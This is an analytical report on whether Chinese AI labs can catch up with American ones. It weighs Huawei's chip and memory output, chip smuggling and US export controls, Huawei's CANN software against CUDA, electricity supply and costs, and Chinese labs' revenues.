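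Those are the speeds of the two versions of the Ascend 950. Huawei gives its scarce HBM to the 950DT. The 950PR has slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity, and Huawei designed it for reading a user's input, which takes more arithmetic for each byte of memory traffic. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output for 2026 as follows:

| Chip | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
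| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Newly smuggled HBM |

About two-fifths of the compute in this table depends on foreign memory. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which is only beginning to produce HBM in volume.

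If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI estimates that it could make about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. This estimate is a little low because it leaves out chips with slower memory, like the 950PR, although Huawei's published plans don't include more of them. In the same calculation, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing for each gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 to one. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory shrinks to 11 times, but its lead in computing per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so the total gap is still about 100 to one.

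In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China can make 18 times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s a year, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

Over the next two years, then, Huawei would gain more from extra HBM than from better lithography. Lithography should matter more towards 2030, when memory is less scarce and SMIC's older process limits each chip's performance. SMIC's best mass-production process fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the one TSMC will use for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

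Huawei hopes to get around this by stacking one layer of transistors on another, an approach it calls LogicFolding. It aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031 using 5 nm-class layers. China can still import most of the tools for bonding the layers. But yield is again a problem, because a stack works only if both layers do. With the defect density in the example above, about half of two-layer smartphone chips would work, but only 1% to 2% of stacks made from two 800 mm² pieces would. Huawei plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030, while Nvidia expects to ship one in 2028 with much smaller transistors.

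### Joining weaker chips together

Huawei also compensates for weak chips by linking more of them. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slow network leaves them idle. Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 chips, each of which can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips in the same way, but at less than half the speed per chip. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, connects up to 8,192.

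At half an H100 each, those 8,192 chips equal about 4,100 H100e, or 23 racks of Nvidia's current chips. But they can't all communicate at full speed. Huawei puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD, and messages between distant chips share connections that may become congested. The design suits models made of many parts, or "experts", only a few of which work on any one token. Spreading the experts over more chips gives each chip less to do, and the messages between them are short. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is most competitive in large systems, but notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well a SuperPoD works.

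Linking chips into SuperPoDs doesn't increase the supply of chips, and the 320,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill only 39 SuperPoDs. Huawei has already delayed the global rollout of its AI chips because it cannot meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

### Buying, smuggling and renting American chips

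Nvidia's H200 is the best American chip that Chinese companies have had a realistic prospect of buying legally. When Yao spoke, the US government had approved its sale, but the Chinese government had not yet allowed imports. The American licences were still in place in early December 2026, since Rhodium Group says a stricter US government might withdraw them. The Chinese government was still trying to make China more self-reliant by doing without American chips.

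The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The Council wants to keep the export controls, but its arithmetic is plausible. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 and more memory, so three million would have more than doubled the compute China had at the end of 2025.

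The H200 came out in March 2024, which limits how useful it will be in 2029 to 2031, the period the forecast covers. IFP, an American think tank, found in December 2025 that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used chips of the H200's generation. It also found that labs have kept training frontier models on a generation of chips for roughly four years, which for the H200 would end in early 2028. Chinese labs could still use H200s to serve customers after that, which would free newer chips for research.

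Smugglers supply newer models. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, traced them through trade statistics. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China. Taiwan records a shipment's first destination and China records where the goods were made, so servers that travel through Malaysia appear only in the Chinese figures. Some are ordinary servers, but those from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the value at $11 billion or more in 2026. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) gives a similar figure, $10 billion, for restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands.

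If each server costs $400,000 and holds eight chips of 2.5 H100e each, $11 billion buys about 550,000 H100e, over 60% of what Huawei will make in 2026. This estimate is rough, but smuggling is clearly too large to ignore.

Renting chips abroad may have mattered even more to the best Chinese models. A lab can train a model over the internet on chips in another country, and American rules allowed this until November 2026. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) visited a Shanghai AI conference in July. Their *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reported that training Chinese frontier models still relied largely on advanced Nvidia-class hardware abroad.

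On 19 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals. It also introduced licence requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where it saw a high risk of diversion to China. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. According to Nanos and colleagues, data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. They add that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

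If Washington enforces the rule, it could hurt Chinese labs more than the slow progress of Chinese lithography does. The effect would appear only in models that labs train in 2027, so it can't explain why the lag grew in autumn 2026.

Rhodium Group estimated how far American policy could change the compute gap:

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
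|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent from large American cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Enforce controls on rental and smuggling, and withdraw H200 licences | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Rhodium thinks Washington will most likely end up somewhere between these policies. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs, argues for tighter controls. According to Graylin, critics answer that China's workarounds become permanent, while a later government can always change the controls. Both sides could be right, since controls can delay Chinese labs by several years and still leave them less dependent on Nvidia.

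Chinese factories matter most if the US government closes the other routes (last column). In that case, the gap would be 17 to one if Chinese chip output grows slowly and five to one if it grows fast. Yao's condition is therefore much closer to being necessary under strict American controls than under loose ones.

### Why is it hard to leave Nvidia's software?

The other bottleneck Yao named was the software ecosystem. Researchers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which breaks it into operations like multiplying two tables of numbers. For each operation, the chip needs a *kernel*, a small program that divides the work among thousands of processing units and fetches data from memory at the right moment. Nvidia's CUDA supplies the kernels, the tools for writing new ones, and libraries for running them across many chips. Developers have been finding its faults and adding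 to it for nearly two decades.

CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, dates from 2018. A lab that moves to it has to replace or rewrite any kernels it wrote for Nvidia chips, check that the model still gives the same results, and optimize the code for speed again. Some faults appear only when thousands of chips run together for days. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described the software for Chinese chips in 2025 as full of bugs, poorly documented and unstable. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it never completed a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

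Software can change a chip's output as much as a new generation of hardware can. Epoch AI notes that each chip in one Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens a second with one program for serving models and 9,228 with another.

Huawei's position improved in 2026. It designed the Ascend 950 to support the same way of organising work as CUDA, which should make Nvidia programs easier to adapt, and it has published many parts of CANN. On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its own programming tools. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) predict that DeepSeek will mainly use Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. They say the two companies work together because DeepSeek can't buy the compute it needs and Huawei has no leading AI lab of its own to show what its chips can do.

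On 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes it as production code, meaning DeepSeek uses it to serve customers. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports DeepSeek's statement that the system, on Ascend 950DT chips, had already handled large-scale user traffic. Half of all requests got their first token within 277 milliseconds, and the model generated about 138 tokens a second after that.

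This is good evidence that Huawei chips can serve a modern model well, but weaker evidence that they can train one, because training requires far more chips to work together without a serious fault. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, the obstacle that stopped R2 can now be overcome.

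Shan and Patel already call Huawei's ecosystem mature, while Epoch AI wrote a month earlier that CANN was years behind CUDA. DeepSeek's releases came between the two assessments, but the writers may also have been thinking of different users. DeepSeek has engineers who can write their own kernels, while a smaller lab needs software that works without such engineers.

Better software would help to a limited extent. If Chinese labs now get 25% of an Ascend chip's theoretical speed in training and American labs get 40% of an Nvidia chip's, matching the American figure would give the Chinese labs 1.6 times as much useful compute. That gain would be valuable but small compared with a ninefold gap.

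### Does scarcity make labs more efficient?

Lin thought that labs with few chips learn to use them better. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* similarly connects limits on compute with the rise of efficient open-weight models in China. The savings can be large, as DeepSeek's December figures show. Each Ascend chip can process about 26,000 tokens of new input a second. But 97.2% of the input is text the system has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation, so the system reuses the stored results and computes only the other 2.8%. Each chip can therefore accept 930,000 tokens of input a second, about 36 times as many (1 ÷ 0.028).

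The main weakness in the argument from scarcity is that American companies store and reuse results in the same way, and any of them can now read DeepSeek's code. A lab's effective compute is roughly its hardware multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If every lab adopts a method that doubles efficiency, every lab's effective compute doubles and the ratios between them stay the same.

To match a rival with nine times the hardware, a Chinese lab would need methods that are nine times as efficient and that the rival can't copy. Suppose scarcity makes Chinese methods improve fourfold a year while American ones improve threefold, and neither side learns from the other. Chinese labs would then need 7.6 years to make up a ninefold gap (log 9 ÷ log(4/3)). Yao counts quick copying as a Chinese strength, but American labs could copy too. If they copied each improvement after six months, Chinese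 methods would never be more than twice as efficient as theirs, because a fourfold yearly gain is a twofold gain in six months.

Some savings do favour China. Techniques that make slow memory less of a handicap help a Huawei chip more than an Nvidia chip, which has faster memory. American labs might also be slow to adopt a good idea because they have enough compute to waste some. But Epoch AI points out that memory is scarce for Nvidia too, so better algorithms would also ease its constraints. Adapting models to Chinese chips also takes up engineers' time, which Graylin counts as one of the shortage's drawbacks.

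Publishing open-weight models saves Chinese labs compute in another way. Bresnick (2026) observes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure now helps Chinese models spread. When a customer runs Kimi or Qwen in an American data centre, the Chinese lab doesn't have to supply the chips. This partly relieves the problem Lin described, that serving customers used up the compute for research, but the lab may earn little or nothing from that customer.

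### Could one company get enough?

The forecast requires only one Chinese company to lead, so national totals of computing power may make this look harder than it is. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole AI ecosystem more easily than a single training run. A country short of chips can still find enough for one important model, leaving fewer for other projects and customers.

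Parrack considers what would happen if China could pool its compute and the United States could not. If the United States has nine units, divided equally among five labs that each use half for research, each lab has 0.9 units for research. If China has one unit and gives half of it to a single project that serves no customers, the project has 0.5. The US advantage shrinks from 9:1 between the countries to less than 2:1 between a lab and the project, which is small enough for better methods to make up the difference.

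Pooling would be difficult. China's chips are in many places, and a training run can't easily combine Huawei's with Nvidia's. Tencent, Alibaba and the others would have to give up chips they need for their own products, and a project run that way wouldn't really be the kind of company Li was asking about. American compute is also less evenly divided than in the example. Colossus 2 alone has about 1.1 million H100e, more than half of what all of China probably had at the end of 2025.

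Without pooling, a Chinese company has to pay for its own chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion between them in one year, on average about nine times as much per company. In November 2025, Tencent told investors that its capital spending for the year would be lower than it had forecast because the supply of AI chips was limited.

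## Does plentiful electricity make up for a shortage of chips?

Plentiful electricity makes up for inefficient chips, but not for a shortage of them. Huawei's newest AI system needs at least four times as much power as Nvidia's to do the same computing, and China could easily supply the extra power. But to match a one-gigawatt site full of Nvidia's current GB300 systems, Huawei would need about 2.6 million of its best chips, eight times as many as Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026.

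### How much electricity does each country have?

Capacity, measured in gigawatts (GW), is the most that power plants can produce at any moment. Their output over time is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), and one gigawatt running all year produces 8.76 TWh.

China used 10,400 TWh of electricity in 2025, more than twice as much as the United States, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). It added 550 GW of generating capacity that year, including 440 GW of wind and solar, according to industry figures in Ding, Sun and Yang's *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (2026). The United States adds tens of gigawatts a year. China's annual solar additions rose from 55 GW in 2021 to 315 GW in 2025, according to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

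China added generating capacity more slowly in 2026. Capacity rose from 3,890 GW at the end of 2025 (Mysteel, *China's installed solar power capacity up 35.4% to 1.20 billion kilowatts*, 2026) to 4,160 GW at the end of October (Xinhua, *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦*, 2026). The increase of 270 GW is about a third smaller than in the same months of 2025. But demand growth slowed too. Demand grew 3.7% in the first ten months, while the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) had forecast 5.5% for the full year.

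Capacity figures overstate how much electricity China can supply to data centres, which run around the clock, because solar panels produce nothing at night. National Business Daily's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026) reports that the average Chinese plant produced the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full power between January and October, or 33% of the time. A better measure is how much extra electricity the new plants supply. China's consumption grew by about 495 TWh in 2025, and Ding and colleagues report that additional wind, solar and biomass power equalled 97.1% of that growth, which is about 480 TWh, or an average of 55 GW.

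Data centres use a small share of China's electricity. The National Energy Administration's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026) reports that "internet data services" used 89.2 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, up 40.8% from a year earlier. The category made up 1% of national consumption and 8% of the growth, though it may leave out some companies' own server rooms. In the United States, data centres accounted for about half of the growth in electricity demand in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*.

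The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that American demand will rise by nearly 2% a year until 2030, with data centres again accounting for about half of the increase. The United States uses a little over 4,000 TWh a year, so under this forecast data centres would draw roughly 5 GW more each year.

Electricity isn't plentiful everywhere in China. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build data centres, often without considering demand or the local grid. The new five-year plan is meant to correct this by coordinating the locations of computing and renewable power. Remote places with spare power, such as Inner Mongolia, are suitable for training models because training doesn't have to happen near users.

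### How do American companies get around the grid?

Before connecting a large data centre, a grid operator has to check whether its lines and transformers can carry the load, and it often has to build new ones. This can take years, longer than putting up the building. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's buildings at Horinger each took about two years from the start of work on the shell to full operation.

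Some American developers therefore generate their own power from natural gas, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The article cites an IEA estimate that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity could be supplying data centres worldwide by 2030. But this replaces part of the wait for grid connections with a wait for turbines, and turbine orders for data centres rose 70% in 2025.

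On-site plants also have to cope with demand that can jump or drop very quickly, because the chips all pause at the same moments during training to exchange results. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* warns that these swings can stretch an on-site gas plant's capabilities, which makes batteries important. It adds that many of the projects, most of them in the United States, are still at an early stage.

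SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* says that America has forgotten how to expand its grid, while China has added as much capacity since 2011 as the entire American grid has. SemiAnalysis concludes that a company with abundant power can sensibly use less efficient chips and link more of them together.

### How much power would Huawei need to match Nvidia?

Chips made on older processes use more power for each calculation. Huawei lists one cabinet of its Atlas 950 system, with 64 Ascend 950DT chips, at 58,800 trillion 8-bit operations a second on about 100 kW. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives 5,000 trillion for each chip in Nvidia's GB300 system, on 2.12 kW including the chip's share of networking and cooling. (Nvidia advertises twice that speed, presumably by counting a shortcut that skips zeros.) On these figures, the GB300 performs about four times as many operations per kilowatt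 as the Atlas 950, without counting the shortcut. Nvidia says a 100 MW site full of its next system, Vera Rubin, which is now going into full production, performs 700 million trillion operations a second.

At 2.12 kW per chip, a one-gigawatt GB300 site would hold about 472,000 chips, which together would perform 2.36 billion trillion operations a second. Matching that would take 40,100 Huawei cabinets, which at 100 kW each would need 4.0 GW.

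| System | Trillion 8-bit operations a second, per watt | Huawei power to match 1 GW of it | Ascend 950DT chips to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Atlas 950 | 0.59 | – | – |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.36 | 4.0 GW | 2.6 million |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 7.0 | 11.9 GW | 7.6 million |

These figures favour Huawei because they leave out its cooling and some of its networking. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* notes that a full system has 32 communication cabinets for 128 computing cabinets. If these and the cooling add a quarter to the power use, Huawei would need 5 GW to match the GB300 site and 15 GW to match Vera Rubin.

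Nvidia's figure for Vera Rubin is probably optimistic too. It is based on 2.5 kW per chip, but Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown* puts a rack of 72 at 190 to 230 kW, or 2.6 to 3.2 kW per chip. The number format affects the comparison even more. With 16-bit numbers, which labs still use for parts of training, Vera Rubin does only about five times as much computation per watt as the Atlas 950.

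The energy efficiency of Huawei's systems has not clearly improved. *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, by Shilov, calculated that Nvidia's GB200 was 2.3 times as efficient as Huawei's previous system, the CloudMatrix 384. The CloudMatrix 384 performed 0.54 trillion 16-bit operations a second per watt, while the Atlas 950 cabinet performs 0.31 trillion. This may be partly because Huawei designed the newer chip for shorter numbers. The 100 kW figure may also be closer to the cabinet's maximum power draw than to its usual draw.

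China could supply the extra power even in the worst of these cases. Matching a one-gigawatt Vera Rubin site would take 14 GW more than Nvidia's customers need. That is 2.5% of the capacity China added in 2025, and about a quarter of that year's increase in renewable output, which was equivalent to a steady 55 GW. Matching a GB300 site would take an extra 4 GW, or 7% of that increase.

Chips are much harder to get than electricity. Huawei is expected to make 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, and at that rate it would take eight years to make enough for one GB300 site. The 1.5 million AI chips of all kinds that Huawei is likely to make in 2026 would need only about 3 GW, if each draws as much power as a 950DT, including its share of cooling and networking. The renewable power China added in 2025 could run about 28 million such chips.

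### What is cheap power worth?

Electricity is a small part of the cost of owning and running a chip, so cheap power lowers that cost only slightly. SemiAnalysis estimates that a large American cloud company pays $2.31 an hour to own and run one GB300 chip. At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industry pays, the 2.12 kW needed to run the chip costs 19 cents an hour. Free electricity would save about 8%.

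Huawei's customers get less from a low price because they need more power. About 5.4 Ascend 950DTs do the work of one GB300 chip. Epoch AI assumes $20,000 for the Ascend, which has no authoritative price, and about $40,000 for Nvidia's chip. Suppose that power costs 5 cents in China and 9 cents in the United States, and that both run at full power for four years:

| Cost of equal computing over four years | Huawei in China | Nvidia in the United States |
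|---|---|---|
| Chips | $109,000 | $40,000 |
| Electricity | $19,000 | $7,000 |
| Total | $128,000 | $47,000 |

The Chinese company's electricity bill is nearly three times as high, even though it pays 5 cents per unit instead of 9. The lower price saves it about $15,000, but the additional chips cost $69,000 more. Even with free electricity, Huawei's computing would cost more than twice as much. A Chinese lab can't legally buy the GB300, though, so it would compare Huawei's chips with smuggled or rented GB300s, which cost more than the table shows.

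Electricity would also cost little compared with building a real site, Horinger. Epoch AI estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion and that its computing equipment can draw 170 MW. Running that equipment at full power for a year would cost about $74 million at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 1.2% of what the site cost to build.

Cheap power could matter more once China has plenty of chips, because its companies might keep old, inefficient chips running for years after an American company short of power would have replaced them.

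### When would power hold back American labs?

Power becomes the tighter limit when the chips American companies can buy in a year need more electricity than those companies can connect. The 5.9 million AI chips expected from Nvidia in 2026 would draw about 12.5 GW if each needs as much as a GB300 chip. If the United States gets 60% of them and runs them at three-quarters of full power on average, its share would need 5.6 GW, close to the 5 GW of yearly growth the IEA forecasts.

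Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output in 2028 to equal nearly 100 million H100s. If those chips are as efficient as Nvidia says Vera Rubin is, they would draw 28 GW, and the American share would need almost 13 GW on the same assumptions. These figures exclude AI chips from other American companies, such as Google. Unless the United States adds power much faster than the IEA expects, or sends more of the chips abroad, power could become a tighter limit there than chips in 2027 or 2028.

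A 2025 comment on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gave China a serious chance of overtaking the United States in both compute and AI after 2030. The commenter was apparently one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project. The forecast depended on China mastering EUV lithography while American companies ran into worse power shortages. Chinese production with EUV now looks very unlikely by then, so the forecast would have to rest mostly on the power shortages.

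A shortage of power would slow the growth of American computing capacity but not stop it. According to the specifications above, replacing GB300 systems with Vera Rubin triples the computing a site can do with the same electricity. American companies could also build more of their data centres abroad, since sending chips overseas is easier than building power plants at home.

For Chinese labs to catch up, growth in American compute would have to nearly stop. If it stopped completely at the end of 2027, with the US holding seven times China's compute, and China's compute then doubled every year, China would catch up in 2.8 years (log 7 ÷ log 2), in the autumn of 2030. If American compute still grew by 50% a year through more efficient chips and some new power, catching up would take 6.8 years, until late 2034.

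## Will businesses pay enough for Chinese AI?

Businesses now pay enough to keep several Chinese AI companies growing fast, but far too little to fund research on the American scale. The start-ups Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax had combined annualized sales of about $3.4 billion in August 2026, while OpenAI's were about $50 billion in November. Chinese labs have a problem in both of the markets Yao mentioned. At home they face little competition from the best American models, but customers have been reluctant to pay. Customers abroad pay more readily but can also buy a better American model.

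### What is a better model worth?

Yao thought that businesses noticed when a model was better and most consumers didn't. This is because a poor dinner suggestion does a consumer little harm, but a company loses an employee's time whenever the model gets a task wrong. Zhong, who covered the summit for the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, reported Yao as saying that companies worry less about AI being slow than about it being "wrong and uncontrollable".

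In his example of an employee with ten tasks a day, the salary is $200,000 a year. In Geopolitechs' version, the best model gets nine of them right and a weaker one gets five. At 2,000 working hours a year, the employee costs $100 an hour. Suppose that each mistake takes an hour to undo and put right. The employee then spends one hour a day on repairs with the best model and five with the weaker one. Over a month of 21 working days, the best model saves

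(5 − 1) × 1 hour × $100 × 21 = $8,400

Yao gave prices of $200 a month for the best model and $20 to $50 for a weaker one. The employer therefore pays $150 to $180 more and saves $8,400. The best model would be worth the extra money even if each repair took little more than a minute.

Checking makes the difference larger. All ten answers need a check, whichever model wrote them. Suppose a check takes 15 minutes, and the ten tasks would fill an eight-hour day without AI:

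| Model | Checking | Repairs | Total work | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best (nine right) | 2.5 hours | 1 hour | 3.5 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Weaker (five right) | 2.5 hours | 5 hours | 7.5 hours | 0.5 hours |

The best model gets less than twice as many tasks right as the weaker model but saves nine times as much work. If each check took 20 minutes, using the weaker model would make the workday longer than it was without AI.

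This is bad news for a lab whose models usually trail by several months, though nine tasks against five probably exaggerates the difference. If the weaker model got eight tasks right, the best one would save an hour a day, or $2,100 a month, still more than ten times the difference in price. But many businesses pay by the token, not by the month, and for heavy users the price difference can be far more than $180, so a cheaper model may be the sensible choice. The saved hour is also worth $100 only if the employee does something useful with it or the company can manage with fewer people.

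Lower wages reduce the value of AI in China. At $25 an hour, the saving in the original example falls from $8,400 a month to $2,100. That is still about ten times the price of the best subscription, so low wages can't fully explain why Chinese businesses have paid so little.

### How does revenue turn into better models?

A lab can spend its revenue on chips and researchers, use them to train a better model, and sell that model to more customers or at a higher price. Yao thought businesses were still rewarding more intelligent models in this way, with no sign of slowing. Serving customers also takes chips, so a lab can fund research from revenue only if customers pay more than it costs to serve them. The gross margin is the share of revenue left after that cost.

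Zhipu's API business only recently began to earn more than its direct costs. Customers' programs send requests to a model on Zhipu's servers, and customers pay for what they use. The business's gross margin rose from slightly below zero in the first half of 2025 to 24.6% a year later, according to Li Jia (2026), in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*. Zhipu had cut the cost of producing each token by about 80% since January, but it was still spending more than twice its revenue on research.

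In September, Zhipu's managers gave investors a hypothetical example of the loop, which Lü Qian (2026) reported in *智谱高管：算力瓶颈缓解，ARR指引上调至30亿美元*. Zhipu would spend RMB 30 billion (about $4.5 billion) on computing power, with 40% of it for research and 60% for customers. If the customers' share ran at full capacity and full price, it would bring in RMB 40 billion a year. The managers put the highest possible gross margin at 80%, which would give a gross profit of RMB 32 billion. At Zhipu's margin in the first half of the year, the same sales would give less than RMB 10 billion. Zhipu would also need more orders, which were running at about RMB 12 billion a year in early September.

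The managers added that spending only RMB 10 billion would not work, because it would buy too little compute to train models or serve customers. If they are right, the loop requires a minimum level of spending, so a lab with modest sales can't start small and grow.

For now, investors are paying for most of Zhipu's growth. It raised about $4 billion in July and another $5 billion, partly as debt, in September. The total is more than 60 times its revenue for the first half of the year. A lab can therefore expand before its market matures, but investors may not keep providing this much money. Zhipu's shares closed at HK$720 on 16 September, less than half the HK$1,588 that investors had paid in July.

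### How much do AI companies earn?

Start-ups like to quote "ARR", which can mean two things, as LatePost explains in *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026). Annual recurring revenue originally meant income from subscriptions that customers were likely to renew. Annual run rate is all recent revenue, including one-off projects, scaled to a full year. Anthropic uses the run rate, while Zhipu and MiniMax have not made clear which they mean.

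Zhipu's company secretary, Xiao Lei, said that its annualised figure counts orders, according to Wallstreetcn. A $1,200 order for a year's service counts in full at once, but the accounts show $100 a month. Zhipu's annualised figure of $1.6 billion for August implies $133 million of orders that month, nearly as much as the revenue it booked from January to June. Much of the difference is real growth, since the annualised figure was only $530 million to $540 million at the end of June. But Xiao said that Anthropic's annualised revenue had been two to four times its booked revenue, depending on the date, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

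Companies also differ in how they count sales through partners. If a cloud company sells $100 of a lab's model and passes on $30, the lab can report either amount. In September 2026 many outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explained that this figure counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. By OpenAI's usual method, its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026).

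The table converts Chinese currency at 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Company | Revenue for a period in 2026 | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion, July–September | $50 billion, November |
| Anthropic | – | Over $30 billion, April |
| Alibaba, AI products | $2.7 billion, July–September | $10.7 billion (the quarter × 4) |
| Zhipu | $142 million, January–June | $1.6 billion, August |
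| Moonshot | – | Over $1 billion, August |
| MiniMax | $117 million, January–June | Over $800 million, August |
| DeepSeek | $71 million, January–July | – |

OpenAI's quarterly figure comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic gave its figure in April, when it announced a chip deal with Google and Broadcom. The figures for Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax come from their published results, except the annualised ones, which managers gave to investors. Moonshot and DeepSeek have published no accounts. LatePost took DeepSeek's revenue from a report by The Information. Moonshot's revenue comes from people who told Bloomberg what the company had said to investors, as Yang Liang reports in *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (2026).

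Alibaba earns by far the most from AI of the Chinese companies in the table. It reported RMB 17.9 billion in revenue from AI-related products for the quarter, and said this revenue had at least doubled year on year for 13 quarters in a row. But some of it comes from other AI companies. When a start-up rents Alibaba's servers to train a model, the rent counts as Alibaba's AI revenue, even if the money comes from the start-up's investors.

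Tencent reports its cloud and AI sales together with payments and lending, so its AI revenue is hard to isolate. In its results for the same quarter, Tencent said that WorkBuddy, an AI tool for office work, had more than ten million daily users who consumed over 100 trillion tokens a day, which it believes is more than any other AI product in China. Tencent's adjusted operating profit was RMB 68.1 billion, and it would have been RMB 83.3 billion without the new AI products, according to DoNews' *腾讯Q3营收同比增长8%，加速推进AI化变革* (2026). The new products therefore lost about RMB 15 billion in those three months, which Tencent's other businesses can easily cover.

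Xiao compared Zhipu's revenue of $1.6 billion to Anthropic's in March 2025, which put Zhipu 17 months behind, down from 24. The comparison is fair, but it makes Zhipu look closer than it is, because Anthropic's revenue then grew to more than $30 billion in about 13 months. Zhipu hopes to reach $3 billion by the end of 2026. If it did, and then quadrupled its revenue every year while OpenAI's doubled, Zhipu would catch up with OpenAI around the start of 2031, just as the period in Yao's forecast ends.

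### Why have Chinese businesses paid so little?

One explanation is that Chinese companies are not used to paying for software. Yao and Yang Qiang both said in January that willingness to pay was weaker in China. Lin Junyang said American companies that sell access to models had told him how surprised they were by the number of tokens programmers used, and that he had not yet seen such demand in China. MiniMax's results fit this explanation. The Shanghai company earned 60.8% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 outside mainland China, as Bu Shuqing (2026) reported in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*.

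The same accounts also contain evidence against it. MiniMax's revenue from mainland China grew more than fivefold from a year earlier, while its foreign revenue roughly tripled. Growth in Alibaba's cloud sales to outside customers has also accelerated. It was 35% in the last quarter of 2025, according to National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. It then rose to 40% in January to March, according to an Alibaba filing, to 45% in the June quarter and to 64% in the September quarter. Yicai lists internet companies, carmakers, robotics firms, banks and biotech companies among the customers that were expanding their use, so demand is not limited to AI labs.

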